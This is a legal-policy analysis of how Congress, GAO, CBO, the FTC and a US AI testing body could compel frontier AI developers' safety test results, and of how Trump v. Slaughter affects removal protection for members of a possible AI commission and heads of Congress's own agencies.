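The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bowsher v. Merck & Co.* shows how little access to a company's records a contract may give. Merck had sold the government ordinary medicines at fixed prices under four contracts from 1973, each of which let GAO examine "directly pertinent" records. In August 1974 GAO demanded Merck's cost records, and Merck sued. In April 1983, almost nine years after the demand, the Court ruled that GAO could see what it cost to make and deliver the medicines, but not what Merck spent on research, marketing or administration. It excluded those costs because they supported the whole business and Congress had wanted to prevent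 "snooping".

A frontier model resembles Merck's medicines. A developer trains it once and sells it to everyone, so its pre-release tests are research for the whole business rather than work for one agency. If the Defense Department had paid for a particular biological test, GAO could probably see the results of that test but would have a hard time getting the others. Under the Merck decision, however, Congress could require contractors to open all their cost records as a condition of doing business with the government. Congress could now write a broader clause into AI contracts, though it would bind only developers that want federal customers.

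### CBO and the Office of Technology Assessment

The U.S. Code's *Congressional Budget Office* (2024) requires government agencies and commissions to give CBO's director any available material the director considers necessary, but it places no such requirement on companies.

Even getting data from agencies has been slow. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2021) reported that it had more than 20 active data agreements with other agencies and that reaching an agreement had taken from less than a month to five years. Delays were more common when CBO was estimating the cost of a proposal that the agency opposed. In September 2024, Congress tried to fix this by requiring agencies to hand over data with or without a written agreement. They can no longer refuse because another law makes the data confidential, as long as CBO protects it equally well.

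CBO can sometimes see company secrets this way. Drug makers report confidential rebates to the government's health insurance agency, which shares them with CBO. If Congress asked what a mandatory testing program would cost, CBO could get CAISSI's spending records but would have to rely on developers to share their own voluntarily.

*The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* (U.S. Congress, 1972) let OTA's board subpoena witnesses and documents from anyone by majority vote, a power that neither CBO nor GAO has. The board had six voting members from each party, so a subpoena needed support from both. The Act did not specify what would happen to someone who ignored a subpoena, and the board would probably have had to ask the House or Senate to enforce it.

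The Act also barred OTA from operating laboratories or test facilities, so a revived OTA with the same statute could demand a developer's test results but could not check them in its own laboratory. It could pay an outside group to do so.

### How agencies compel evidence

An executive agency can issue a subpoena only if a statute authorizes it. Congress has granted many such powers, and a 2002 Justice Department study counted about 335. An agency's demand usually starts the same way as a congressional committee's, with a letter and a deadline. But if the company refuses, the agency, unlike the committee, has a well-established way to seek enforcement from a judge.

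Judges require very little of an agency that demands evidence. The test comes from *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), in which the FTC had ordered salt producers to stop certain pricing practices and then demanded reports on whether they had obeyed. The Supreme Court enforced the demand, requiring only that the agency have authority over the subject, that the demand be reasonably definite, and that the information be relevant. An agency does not need evidence of wrongdoing and may investigate just to check that a company is obeying the law.

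The FTC's ordinary tool in consumer protection cases is the civil investigative demand, a subpoena that can require documents, written answers and testimony. The company has about 20 days to ask the commissioners to cancel or narrow it. If they decline and the company still refuses to comply, the FTC's lawyers ask a federal judge to order it to. In October 2026 the commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic over recent safety incidents (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*).

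The FTC can also order companies to file special reports, even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent orders to five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about investments and partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children. A special report can reveal more than existing documents because the company has to answer the FTC's questions. The fine for ignoring an order is only several hundred dollars a day, which is trivial for a large developer, but the FTC can also get a court to compel the company to comply.

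A company can still delay handing over evidence, especially when lawyers are involved. The FTC subpoenaed the drug maker Boehringer Ingelheim in 2009 about a settlement with a competitor, and the two sides were still arguing in 2018 over which documents were confidential legal advice. An AI developer that put its lawyers in charge of dangerous-capability tests could try to withhold the results on the same grounds. This should fail for the raw scores, since a company cannot make facts confidential by sending them to a lawyer, but it might work for memos interpreting the scores.

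The FTC's commissioners also have to be willing to ask, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* a president who favored a developer could discourage them.

Some agencies can also inspect sites and physical evidence. Workplace safety officials can visit a factory, and the National Transportation Safety Board can examine wreckage. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner objects. They can get one without suspecting a violation if the visit follows a neutral inspection schedule. The Court has allowed warrantless inspections in a few closely regulated industries, such as mining, but AI is not one of them.

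Inspection would matter a great deal for AI because a subpoena for test results produces only the results of tests that the company chose to run. If its staff never checked whether the model could help someone make a nerve agent, there may be no document to produce. An inspector with access to the model could run the missing test. The law is unsettled on whether an FTC demand could force a developer to provide a working copy of a model, so a statute meant to allow this should do so explicitly.

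### CAISSI's lack of a subpoena

CAISSI has none of these powers and relies on its voluntary agreements. The Commerce secretary cannot give it a subpoena by memo.

Other parts of the executive branch have more power to demand evidence. Commerce's export-control bureau can issue subpoenas and inspect premises to enforce export laws, although it would struggle to explain why it needed a model's biological test scores for a product sold domestically. The Defense Production Act, which the bureau relied on for its abandoned reporting rule, lets the president collect information from companies about the country's industrial capacity. But Congress has to keep renewing that power, and companies would probably challenge its use for routine safety tests.

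Voluntary access has some legal protection, because deliberately lying to federal officials about a material fact is a crime even when the speaker had no duty to talk to them. This rule covers a developer that deliberately sends CAISI false results, even though it could have declined to send any.

Cooperation can also produce evidence that a subpoena would not. Engineers who want to help will explain which scores they distrust and switch off a model's safeguards for a test, while an engineer answering a subpoena will let the lawyers decide what to say. But CAISI relies on cooperation, and the developer with the most to hide is the most likely to stop cooperating.

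### Could GAO check the security of model weights?

*The Great American AI Act* (2026), a House discussion draft from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, would have the Government Accountability Office (GAO) study how well developers protect their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights has the model. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the group behind the draft.

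The draft would require GAO to report within one year on the physical, digital and other protections for the weights of highly capable models, assess whether those protections are good enough to prevent theft, and make recommendations. This is a looser task than the audit of security measures that Cybersecurity Dive described. The section that orders the report gives GAO no new right to see company records.

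GAO's present access would not be enough for an audit. GAO could collect what agencies know, such as the Defense Department's records of whether contractors follow NIST's security controls, but a developer may keep its weights on computers those controls do not cover. GAO could also invoke its contract rights and argue that an agency using a model has a direct interest in whether somebody can steal or alter it. This argument is stronger than the one GAO made about Merck's research costs, but a company could still reply that its central security systems serve every customer. The report would be due long before a court settled the question.

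GAO would most likely produce a study based on interviews with companies that agreed to talk. The study might still be useful, particularly if GAO listed the companies that refused. But while auditors can learn a company's security policy from interviews, they would need access logs and permission to attempt a break-in to find out whether staff follow it.

The draft would give GAO another way to get evidence. Large developers would have to hire independent verification organizations, which are private assessors licensed by the government, to check whether the developers follow their own safety plans. Those plans must cover the security of model weights, and the assessors would report their audits to Commerce's testing center, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*. GAO could then request the audits as agency records. But the audits might not be ready in time,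 because Commerce would have to license the assessors before they could audit anyone, and GAO's report is due in a year.

Congress has given GAO stronger powers to collect evidence in other laws. The U.S. Code's *Powers and duties of Comptroller General*, from the 1975 energy law, lets the Comptroller General subpoena testimony and records and require written answers under oath. The U.S. Code's *Comptroller General, powers and duties* provides for court orders to enforce similar subpoenas and includes a rule on trade secrets. The Social Security Act also gives GAO subpoena power, as the Social Security Administration's *Issuance of Subpenas by Comptroller General* sets out. The pandemic-aid law in the U.S. Code also authorized GAO to inspect facilities and interview staff of private companies that received aid. Borrowing a paragraph from these laws would make the proposed weight-security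 report close to an audit.

### Trade secrets and classified results

A company cannot refuse a congressional committee's subpoena just because the information it seeks is a trade secret. The company can ask the committee to read the documents in private, and committees often agree, but they don't have to. The Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in Congress, so a developer could do little if a member read its test methods aloud at a hearing.

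Congress's power to obtain lawyers' advice is more contested. Committees have long claimed that they can decide whether to honor attorney-client privilege, but the Supreme Court remarked in *Mazars* that people who receive congressional subpoenas keep that privilege.

The FTC must protect trade secrets from the public, but it cannot withhold them from Congress. If a committee asks for a company's confidential material, the FTC must tell the company. GAO must keep an agency's records as confidential as the agency does, and its staff face the same penalties for leaks as the agency's staff. GAO's statute also gives it no authority to withhold information from Congress.

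The Merck dispute shows why companies worry about sharing information voluntarily. GAO began a voluntary study of the drug industry and agreed to keep each company's figures anonymous. Two senators and their staffs insisted that only publication would serve their purpose, and GAO then sent formal demands to the six companies that had cooperated. An AI developer might therefore show CAISSI less, for fear that cooperating would lead to similar demands. Congress could reduce the problem with a statute that limits what anyone may do with voluntarily shared results, though this would somewhat weaken its own oversight.

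The executive branch also decides who may see classified results. Information about designing nuclear weapons is secret by law even if a private company produced it. A company could therefore break the law by giving committee staff without the right clearance a transcript in which a model explained part of a weapon's design. Members of Congress do not need clearances, but most would need expert staff to understand the transcript. GAO and the FTC also need cleared staff, and the president can stop GAO from suing for the evidence by designating the work as intelligence.

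### One request, four routes

Suppose a developer has trained but not released a model that is rumored to have done alarmingly well on the company's internal tests of biological weapons knowledge. Someone in government wants the full results, including the questions, the model's answers and the staff's notes.

| Who asks | Likely obstacle | Remedy | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committee | The majority won't issue a subpoena, or the company calls the results too dangerous to share | A Senate lawsuit, or a contempt referral from either chamber | Weeks if the company cooperates; about a year if it fights the Senate, and probably longer for the House |
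| GAO | It has no right to the company's research records | Request any copy that CAISSI holds | At least 40 days from the formal request before GAO can sue Commerce, and it might lose |
| FTC | The company asks the commissioners to withdraw the demand, then waits for a lawsuit | A court order | Several months in a simple case; years if the company claims legal confidentiality |
| CAISSI | The company declines or sends a summary | None | Days if the company is willing; otherwise there is no end date |

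The committee should explain in writing which law it is considering and why these results are relevant to it. That would answer an objection based on *Watkins*. It should also offer to read the answers in a secure room, since the company's concern about a leak would be reasonable.

The FTC would want a connection to consumers. If the developer had publicly promised not to release a model that failed its biological tests, the FTC could demand the results to check whether the developer had kept its promise. Without such a promise, the FTC could order a special report on how the company tests its models, which would raise fewer questions about the FTC's authority than demanding the results.

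CAISI is the sensible place to start, because its staff could have the results within days and would understand them. The developer would be more likely to hand them over if it believed a committee chair was ready to issue a subpoena the following week. None of these requests would stop the company from releasing the model in the meantime.

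## Can Congress still protect the members of an AI commission from dismissal?

Congress almost certainly cannot protect the members of an AI commission from dismissal if the commission writes rules, penalizes companies or sues them. In June 2026, six Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss such officials for any reason. On the same day, a different majority let the Federal Reserve, the central bank, keep its removal protection. The justices also left some questions open about officials who do other kinds of work. A few of a commission's other features still constrain a president.

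### The law from 1926 to 2021

The Constitution lets Congress remove officials by impeachment and mentions no other way to dismiss them. An 1876 law required the president to get the Senate's consent before dismissing certain postmasters. President Woodrow Wilson dismissed Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without that consent, and Myers sued for his lost pay. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Myers v. United States* (1926). Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, reasoned that a president cannot carry out the laws alone and so must be free to dismiss subordinates he can no longer be responsible for. Taft also relied on the First Congress, which set up the earliest departments in 1789 on the understanding that the president could dismiss their heads.

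In Myers's case, the Senate had claimed a veto over the dismissal. It was less clear whether Congress could list the permitted grounds for dismissal and stay out of individual cases. Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor*, the justices unanimously said it could, at least for the FTC. Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a combative conservative commissioner, two years into a seven-year term. The Court distinguished Myers's case because, it said, the FTC exercised no executive power. It reasoned that the commissioners were helping Congress when they wrote reports and helping judges when they recommended remedies in antitrust cases. This was a strange description of an agency that could order companies to change how they did business, but Congress relied on the decision to create dozens of commissions.

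The Supreme Court's support for removal protection peaked in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988). The case concerned an independent counsel, a prosecutor whom judges appointed to investigate senior officials and whom the attorney general could dismiss only for good cause. Because prosecution is plainly executive work, the Court could not rely on its 1935 reasoning. Chief Justice William Rehnquist instead asked whether the protection kept the president from doing his job, and seven of the eight justices who took part thought it did not. They gave weight to the counsel's narrow duties and to her status as an inferior officer, an official who works under someone the president has appointed with the Senate's consent.

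The Court later began to limit these protections. *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010) concerned a board Congress created after the Enron scandal to regulate auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission could dismiss the board's members only for serious misconduct, and everyone in the case assumed that the president could dismiss the SEC's own commissioners only for cause, although no statute says so. Five justices held that two layers of protection were unconstitutional. They removed the board members' protection but let the board continue operating.

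In *Seila Law* (2020), five justices ruled that Congress could not protect the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal. *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) extended the ruling to the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. A lawyer defending the protection argued that the housing agency had much narrower powers than the consumer bureau, but the Court held that the president's removal power does not depend on how important an agency is. President Biden replaced the director the same day. Congress therefore could not protect the sole head of an AI agency by giving the agency narrow powers.

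*Collins* also limited what companies gain from these rulings. The housing agency's past decisions stayed in force unless the challengers could show that the unlawful protection had harmed them. An AI developer could not void a safety rule merely because the statute behind it contained an invalid dismissal clause.

### Trump v. Slaughter

When Trump took office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democratic commissioners and two Republicans. The Democratic chair, Lina Khan, resigned within weeks, as chairs customarily do after a change of president. In March, Trump dismissed the other two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but did not accuse either of neglect or misconduct.

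Slaughter sued, and a district judge ordered her reinstatement. The appeals court in Washington refused to pause the order, because *Humphrey's Executor* had dealt with the same agency, the FTC, and the same sentence of law. The Supreme Court paused the order and took the case before the appeals court had decided it. By then Trump had dismissed dozens of officials with removal protection, and members of at least eight agencies had sued, according to the Congressional Research Service.

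Roberts began with the decision to have one president. Most states in the 1780s had governors who could act only with a council's consent, and the Constitution's drafters rejected that model. He reasoned that if one person holds all the executive power, everyone else who uses it is that person's assistant, and someone the president cannot dismiss is not really an assistant. He found the same view in the debates of 1789 and in Taft's opinion.

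Roberts then turned to the FTC's rules, in-house decisions and lawsuits. The Court had already classed all three as executive work, partly in *Buckley*, *Chadha* and *Bowsher*. The reasoning that keeps an AI regulator out of Congress therefore also puts it under the president. Roberts thought little remained of *Humphrey's Executor* and overruled what was left.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She pointed out that the Constitution's text does not grant a power to dismiss officials at will, and that Parliament had often restricted even the English king's power to dismiss them. On her reading, the First Congress debated whether the president could dismiss department heads without the Senate, but never settled whether Congress could limit the grounds for dismissal. Congress had been creating protected commissions since 1887, and more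 than a dozen presidents had gone along with it. Roberts replied that popularity does not make a practice constitutional, and noted that the Court had struck down the legislative veto after Congress had written it into law nearly 300 times.

The historical argument is closer than the majority's tone suggests, but six justices were in the majority. At least two of them would have to change their minds, or be replaced by justices who disagree, before members of an AI commission modeled on the old FTC could count on protection from dismissal.

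### Accountability or expert judgment

The majority's practical argument is that voters know whom to blame for an agency's decisions if the president controls it. Voters cannot remove a commissioner, and when several officials share a decision, each can blame the others. Roberts added that commissioners outside the president's control are still subject to politics, since they tend to become more deferential to Congress. He quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, then a law professor, that made the same point.

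In his concurrence, Justice Neil Gorsuch describes Humphrey as a former congressman with ties to the lumber industry, which an FTC investigation had embarrassed, and finds little sign that he was chosen for his expertise.

Before the ruling, as Sotomayor noted, presidents already chose the FTC's chair, shaped its budget and could dismiss commissioners who neglected their duties. The agency's priorities shifted with each change of administration from Bush to Biden. Caruso (2026), who supports the ruling, therefore goes too far in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* by writing that protected commissioners had "no meaningful check on their power".

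Her own argument was that officials who fear dismissal may go easy on the president's friends and hard on his enemies, and that able people may not want the job. She also valued continuity, because businesses plan around rules they expect to outlast an election.

Both arguments apply to AI, but to different parts of the work. How much risk the public should accept in return for better medicines is a value judgment, and voters have a good claim to control it through someone they elect. Whether a model gave a tester working instructions for culturing a virus is a question of fact, and letting a president control the answer doesn't help voters and may mislead them. A regulator has to do both kinds of work, but the law on dismissal applies the same rule to the whole agency.

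Gorsuch joined the majority but worried about the result. He thought Congress would "very possibly not" have delegated so much power to these agencies had it known that presidents would come to control them, though he admitted that Congress has also given broad powers to ordinary departments. He wrote that a company out of favor with the White House might survive one agency's investigation, then face a hostile rule from a second agency and a prosecution under a third agency's regulations.

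Congress would find it hard to take back power it has delegated. It can delegate power by simple majorities in a bill the president is glad to sign, but a president will probably veto a bill that removes it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Justice Gorsuch wants judges to enforce stricter limits on what Congress may delegate. No other justice joined his opinion, but drafters should still take it as a warning against telling an AI agency simply to prevent "unreasonable risks". The next president will control whatever power the statute grants, and a future Court may find the grant too vague.

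### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

In August 2025 the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency accused Lisa Cook, one of the Federal Reserve's seven governors, of mortgage fraud. President Trump demanded on social media that she resign and then dismissed her. No president had dismissed a governor in the Fed's 111-year history. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause". Lower courts let Cook keep working while she sued, and the government asked the Supreme Court to let Trump remove her in the meantime.

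In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court refused by five votes to four to let President Trump dismiss Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook. Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the three *Slaughter* dissenters. The immediate ground was procedural, since Cook had never received a proper account of the evidence, a way to respond or a deadline for doing so. Whether the mortgage allegations would justify dismissing her remains open.

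The government had not challenged the protection itself, but Justice Clarence Thomas did in his dissent, and Roberts answered him. The First Congress chartered a national bank in 1791 whose directors answered to private shareholders. A second bank followed in 1816, and the president appointed only five of its 25 directors. The founders feared that even a suspicion of political meddling would ruin confidence in the currency. Roberts concluded that the Federal Reserve follows this tradition and may therefore have similar independence.

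Several justices found the distinction weak. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw "serious tension" with *Slaughter*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Thomas objected that the early banks did not regulate anyone. Sotomayor, who voted for Cook, asked in her *Slaughter* dissent why the founders' worry about political interference should apply only to money.

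### Could an AI commission fit an exception?

Lawyers for an AI commission could argue that political meddling with safety tests would destroy confidence in them, much as it would in a currency. But the Congressional Research Service thinks the justices may look for a founding-era body that resembles the agency before them. The nearest match for a testing agency is probably the Mint Board of 1792, which oversaw a yearly test of the purity of the nation's coins. The *Slaughter* dissenters cited that board as partly independent. Roberts replied that most of its members were cabinet secretaries, whom the president could dismiss, and that the president could remove even the chief justice from the board.

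Congress could not protect AI regulators from dismissal by giving AI regulation to the Federal Reserve. The Supreme Court warned in a footnote that its ruling does not cover new regulatory powers only distantly related to monetary policy.

Congress has a better chance of protecting adjudicators, officials who decide disputes as judges do. The Court expressly left open whether members of bodies such as the Tax Court can be protected, and in 1958 it had protected members of a commission that only decided compensation claims from wartime prisoners and internees. A tribunal that decided claims from people harmed by AI systems might also qualify, but it would have to wait for someone to bring a claim and would be of little use for testing models. The exception may also be narrow. In an earlier emergency ruling, the justices thought that the Merit Systems Protection Board, which mainly hears appeals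 from federal employees, probably exercises considerable executive power.

Congress has a stronger case for protecting the members of a purely advisory commission, because all six justices in the majority accepted that Congress may have independent agencies to assist it. An AI commission that held hearings, tested models that developers volunteered and reported to Congress might qualify. But it could not sue a developer that ignored its subpoena, because the Court regards the power to seek a judge's order as executive. A congressional committee would have to issue and enforce the subpoena instead. Whether the protection held might also depend on where in government the commission sat. In a related dispute, the Court let the Register of Copyrights, who works in the Library of Congress, stay in office during her lawsuit, but it did not decide who may dismiss her.

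The exception for inferior officers may be the most useful one for AI testing. Congress might create a chief tester inside Commerce whom the secretary would appoint and could dismiss only for neglect or misconduct. *Morrison* and an 1886 decision about a naval cadet support this arrangement, and *Slaughter* overruled neither. The tester's duties would have to stay narrow. An official who measures what a model can do and publishes the result might qualify, but one who decides whether the model may be sold probably would not.

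An AI commission could also have a chief tester who is protected from dismissal. In *Free Enterprise Fund*, the Supreme Court objected to two layers of protection, and *Slaughter* has removed the upper one, which covered the commissioners. The tester's protection may now be safer from legal challenge under commissioners whom the president can dismiss at will than it was under a fully independent commission.

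Job protections for inferior officers and career civil servants are not secure. Jones Day (2026) expects the ruling to encourage arguments that the president's removal power covers them too. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that some of the majority's language was "exceptionally broad" and could give Trump direct control over nearly all federal employees. A separate 2026 regulation has already moved tens of thousands of policy-related positions into a category with weaker job protection.

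Even if the protection were valid, a president who could not dismiss the chief tester directly could tell the Commerce secretary to do it, and replace a secretary who refused. In October 1973, Richard Nixon lost his attorney general and deputy attorney general in one evening before a third official agreed to dismiss the Watergate prosecutor. The protection would still help, because the tester could ask a judge to decide whether the stated cause was real, and the dispute would be public.

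### What the commission form still offers

Congress can still give an agency several members with staggered terms, but without removal protection, a fixed term only limits how long a member can serve. The president can dismiss the member before the term ends.

The limit on seats for one party is legally less certain. It restricts whom the president may appoint, and the Supreme Court has never ruled whether Congress may do that. In 1993 the D.C. Circuit declined to decide the question for the Federal Election Commission, because it could not tell whether the limit had changed any president's choice. Defenders can argue that Congress has always set qualifications for federal jobs, a practice Taft accepted in *Myers*. Opponents will quote Roberts's statement that Congress may not "saddle" a president with people he cannot work with. The limit is also easy to evade, because it caps the president's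 party at three of five seats but does not require anyone to fill the other two.

Open-meeting requirements are legally safer. A 1976 law requires most commissions to meet in public, with exceptions for matters such as trade secrets. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned such general procedural rules. Public votes are most useful when someone dissents and explains why, so they lose much of their value once one party's members are gone.

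Congress could also make the president explain a dismissal. It already requires 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before the president removes an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog. Trump ignored that rule when he dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025. A federal judge later found that Trump had broken the law but declined to reinstate them, since he could have given notice and dismissed them a month later. After *Slaughter*, the government may well argue that the notice rule is unconstitutional.

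The Senate's role in appointments is the strongest check that remains. When a president dismisses a department official, a temporary replacement can often take over immediately. The law on temporary appointments does not cover members of independent commissions, so a new commissioner normally has to wait for a Senate vote. Congress can also set a quorum, a minimum number of members who must take part before the commission can act, so that if dismissals leave too few members, the commission cannot act until enough seats are filled.

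Several agencies lost their quorums in 2025:

- The National Labor Relations Board needs three of its five members. Trump's dismissal of Gwynne Wilcox in January left two. Apart from a few weeks when court orders restored her, the board could not decide cases until the Senate confirmed two new members in December.
- The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces workplace discrimination law, fell from four members to two when Trump dismissed two Democrats in January. It regained its quorum in October.
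- The Merit Systems Protection Board lost its quorum in the spring, after one member retired and Trump dismissed another, Cathy Harris. It had a quorum again by October.
- The Federal Election Commission needs four of its six members. One dismissal and two resignations left it with three at the start of May, and it could not open investigations or impose penalties.

Other agencies kept operating with very few members. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) describes dismissals of Democrats at agencies including those that guard against unsafe products. By late August 2025, the Consumer Product Safety Commission had only one of its five commissioners left. The FTC had two members when the Court ruled, but its rules require only a majority of the members in office for a quorum.

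The lack of a quorum can also hinder a president. In January 2025, the Republican in charge of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission wanted to withdraw guidance on workplace harassment, but she had to wait for a third member. The commission withdrew it a year later. Because a quorum rule only stops an agency from acting, it would hold back a president who wanted an AI commission to punish a disfavored developer or repeal a testing rule, but not one who wanted the commission to leave developers alone. That president could dismiss the members and leave their seats empty.

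### A five-member AI commission changes hands

Suppose Congress creates an AI commission with five members. One member's term ends each year, and neither party may hold more than three seats. When a new president takes office, the other party holds three seats and the president's party holds two. For simplicity, assume that nobody resigns early and that the Senate confirms each replacement promptly.

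Under the old law, the president had to wait for one opponent's term to end to gain a majority, which took one to three years. It took one year if an opponent held the first seat to expire, and three if the president's two allies held the first two, because replacing an ally left the count unchanged. In practice the wait was often shorter because of the custom that Khan followed.

Now the president can dismiss opponents on the first day, and how much that achieves depends on the voting rules.

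| What a valid vote requires | President's best first-day move | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of the members in office | Dismiss all three opponents | The president's allies control the commission 2–0 |
| Three members present | Dismiss two opponents | The allies lead 2–1, as long as the remaining opponent attends |
| Four members present | Dismiss one opponent | A 2–2 tie until the Senate confirms a replacement |
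| Four votes in favor | No dismissal gives control | The commission cannot act without a vote from outside the president's party |

The four-vote rule looks strongest, and the Congressional Research Service lists supermajority voting among the options Congress still has. It works only if the courts uphold the party limit, and a president could weaken it by appointing a friendly independent. It would also slow the commission's rulemaking, even on rules that AI developers and safety researchers both wanted. A quorum of four is probably the better compromise, because a president who dismissed members would need the Senate to confirm replacements before the commission could act, but the minority would not have a permanent veto.

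The FTC's recent history suggests that dismissing commissioners does more than secure a majority for the president. Khan's resignation left the commission split 2–2, and the Senate confirmed Trump's nominee in April 2025. Republicans would therefore have had a 3–2 majority within weeks of the dismissals even if Slaughter and Bedoya had stayed. Their removal left no Democrat on the commission who could read the confidential files or publish a dissent. On an AI commission, the minority members might be the only people outside the president's party who had seen a developer's unpublished test results.

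## Who can dismiss the heads of Congress's own agencies?

Congress can dismiss the heads of GAO and CBO, and no statute lets the president dismiss either. The president still has some influence over GAO because he nominates its head. He can probably dismiss the Librarian of Congress. Trump did so in May 2025, and two days later the White House tried to dismiss a senior Library official who had just published a report on AI.

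### The rules for hiring and firing

Congress can remove a Comptroller General before the 15-year term ends by impeachment or by joint resolution. Impeachment takes a majority of the House and two-thirds of the Senate. Congress may remove a Comptroller General by joint resolution only after notice and a chance for a hearing, and only for permanent disability, inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance, or a felony or conduct involving moral turpitude. The president could veto the resolution, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. Congress has never removed a Comptroller General.

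CBO's director has much less protection. The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate appoint the director after hearing from the two budget committees. The director serves a renewable four-year term, but either chamber can end it early by a simple majority vote, without giving a reason. The current term expires on January 3, 2027, when a new Congress begins, although a director may stay until the two leaders name a successor.

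In February 2023, President Biden dismissed the Architect of the Capitol, who runs the Capitol's buildings. Congress then moved the power to appoint the Architect from the president to a commission of 12 of its own members. The commission can also remove the Architect by majority vote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch Agency Appointments* (2024).

| Official | Who appoints | Term | Who can remove |
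|---|---|---|---|
| Comptroller General (GAO) | President, with Senate consent | 15 years, once only | Congress, by impeachment or by joint resolution for listed causes |
| Director of CBO | Speaker and president pro tempore | 4 years, renewable | Either chamber, for any reason |
| Architect of the Capitol | Commission of 12 members of Congress | 10 years, renewable | The same commission |
| Librarian of Congress | President, with Senate consent | 10 years, renewable | The statute is silent; Trump dismissed one in 2025 |
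| Register of Copyrights | Librarian of Congress | None fixed | The Librarian |

### GAO's vacancy

Gene Dodaro's term as Comptroller General ended on December 29, 2025, and Orice Williams Brown, GAO's chief operating officer, took over the next day as acting head. By law, a deputy Comptroller General fills a vacancy, but the Senate has not confirmed a deputy since the Nixon administration, as Roll Call's *GAO chief’s pending exit tees up battle for a successor* (2025) explains. Without a deputy, the outgoing Comptroller General designates someone from GAO's staff. Dodaro chose Brown, who serves until the Senate confirms a successor, according to GAO's *Acting U.S. Comptroller General*.

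A president almost certainly could not install his own acting head at GAO. The Vacancies Act, the 1998 law under which presidents name most acting officials, expressly excludes GAO. The Constitution lets a president fill vacancies temporarily while the Senate is in recess, but the Supreme Court held in 2014 that a break of less than ten days is normally too short. The Senate avoids longer breaks by holding brief sessions every few days.

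Under a 1980 law, the bipartisan commission of ten congressional leaders recommends names to the president before a permanent appointment. In 1981 its members agreed on eight names, and Ronald Reagan picked one, Charles Bowsher. *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* (Krawzak, 2026) recounts that the next two commissions split along party lines and sent separate lists. Bill Clinton found a candidate, David Walker, who was on the Republican list, the Democratic list and his own. The vacancies those two split commissions handled each lasted more than two years.

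In November 2026, after Democrats won the midterm elections, Republican leaders skipped the commission. On a Wednesday afternoon, Republican committee staff asked some Democratic offices for suggestions by 8 a.m. the next day. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee that handles the nomination, said Democrats had known about the vacancy for months and only needed to submit a list. Walker, who held the job for nearly ten years, said that bypassing the commission would damage the credibility of whoever got the post.

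On November 16 Trump nominated Eric Ueland, the deputy director for management at the White House budget office, to head GAO. GAO has repeatedly found that the administration broke the law by withholding money Congress had appropriated, and in September 2026 it called the cancellation of $810 million illegal. Ueland's superior, Russell Vought, replied that GAO had become "hyper partisan" (Krawzak, 2026, *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*).

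Ueland told senators at his hearing that he was not "a plant" (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026, *‘I’m not here as a plant.’*). He persuaded at least one early Republican critic, John Curtis of Utah, according to Talking Points Memo's *Curtis Is Convinced Vought’s Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO’s ‘Independence’* (2026). The committee advanced his nomination on December 1, and the Senate was expected to vote before the end of the year. Another Republican, Thom Tillis, has kept Ueland out of the group of nominees whom senators will confirm in a single vote, according to Heckman's *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee as Senate tees up year-end confirmation* (2026).

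An appointment would probably still be valid if the president skipped the commission. The 1980 law does not require the president to choose from the commission's list, and judges would be reluctant to overturn a choice the Senate had confirmed. So in practice, the president is bound by the list only if senators insist on it.

Once confirmed, Ueland could serve until 2041. A Democratic Congress could remove him by joint resolution only with Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, so the rule that protects an impartial auditor from an angry president would protect a president's ally equally well.

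The choice of Comptroller General matters for AI oversight because that person decides how GAO carries out a study of CAISSI, including whether to push Commerce for records. The Comptroller General can also sue when the executive branch illegally withholds appropriated money, which could include money for AI testing. *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role* (Rosenberg, 2026) notes that a 2025 Supreme Court ruling suggested nobody else may be able to bring such a suit. GAO has not sued this administration, although members of both parties have urged it to.

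### The Register's report on AI

The Copyright Office is part of the Library of Congress. Its head, the Register of Copyrights, advises Congress on copyright law and runs the national registration system. Carla Hayden, then the Librarian of Congress, appointed Shira Perlmutter to the post in October 2020.

Trump dismissed Hayden on May 8, 2025. The next day Perlmutter released an advance version of a report on whether AI developers may train models on copyrighted works without permission. It concluded that the law probably allows some of this training but that some probably requires a license. On May 10, the White House personnel office told Perlmutter by email that her job was "terminated effective immediately".

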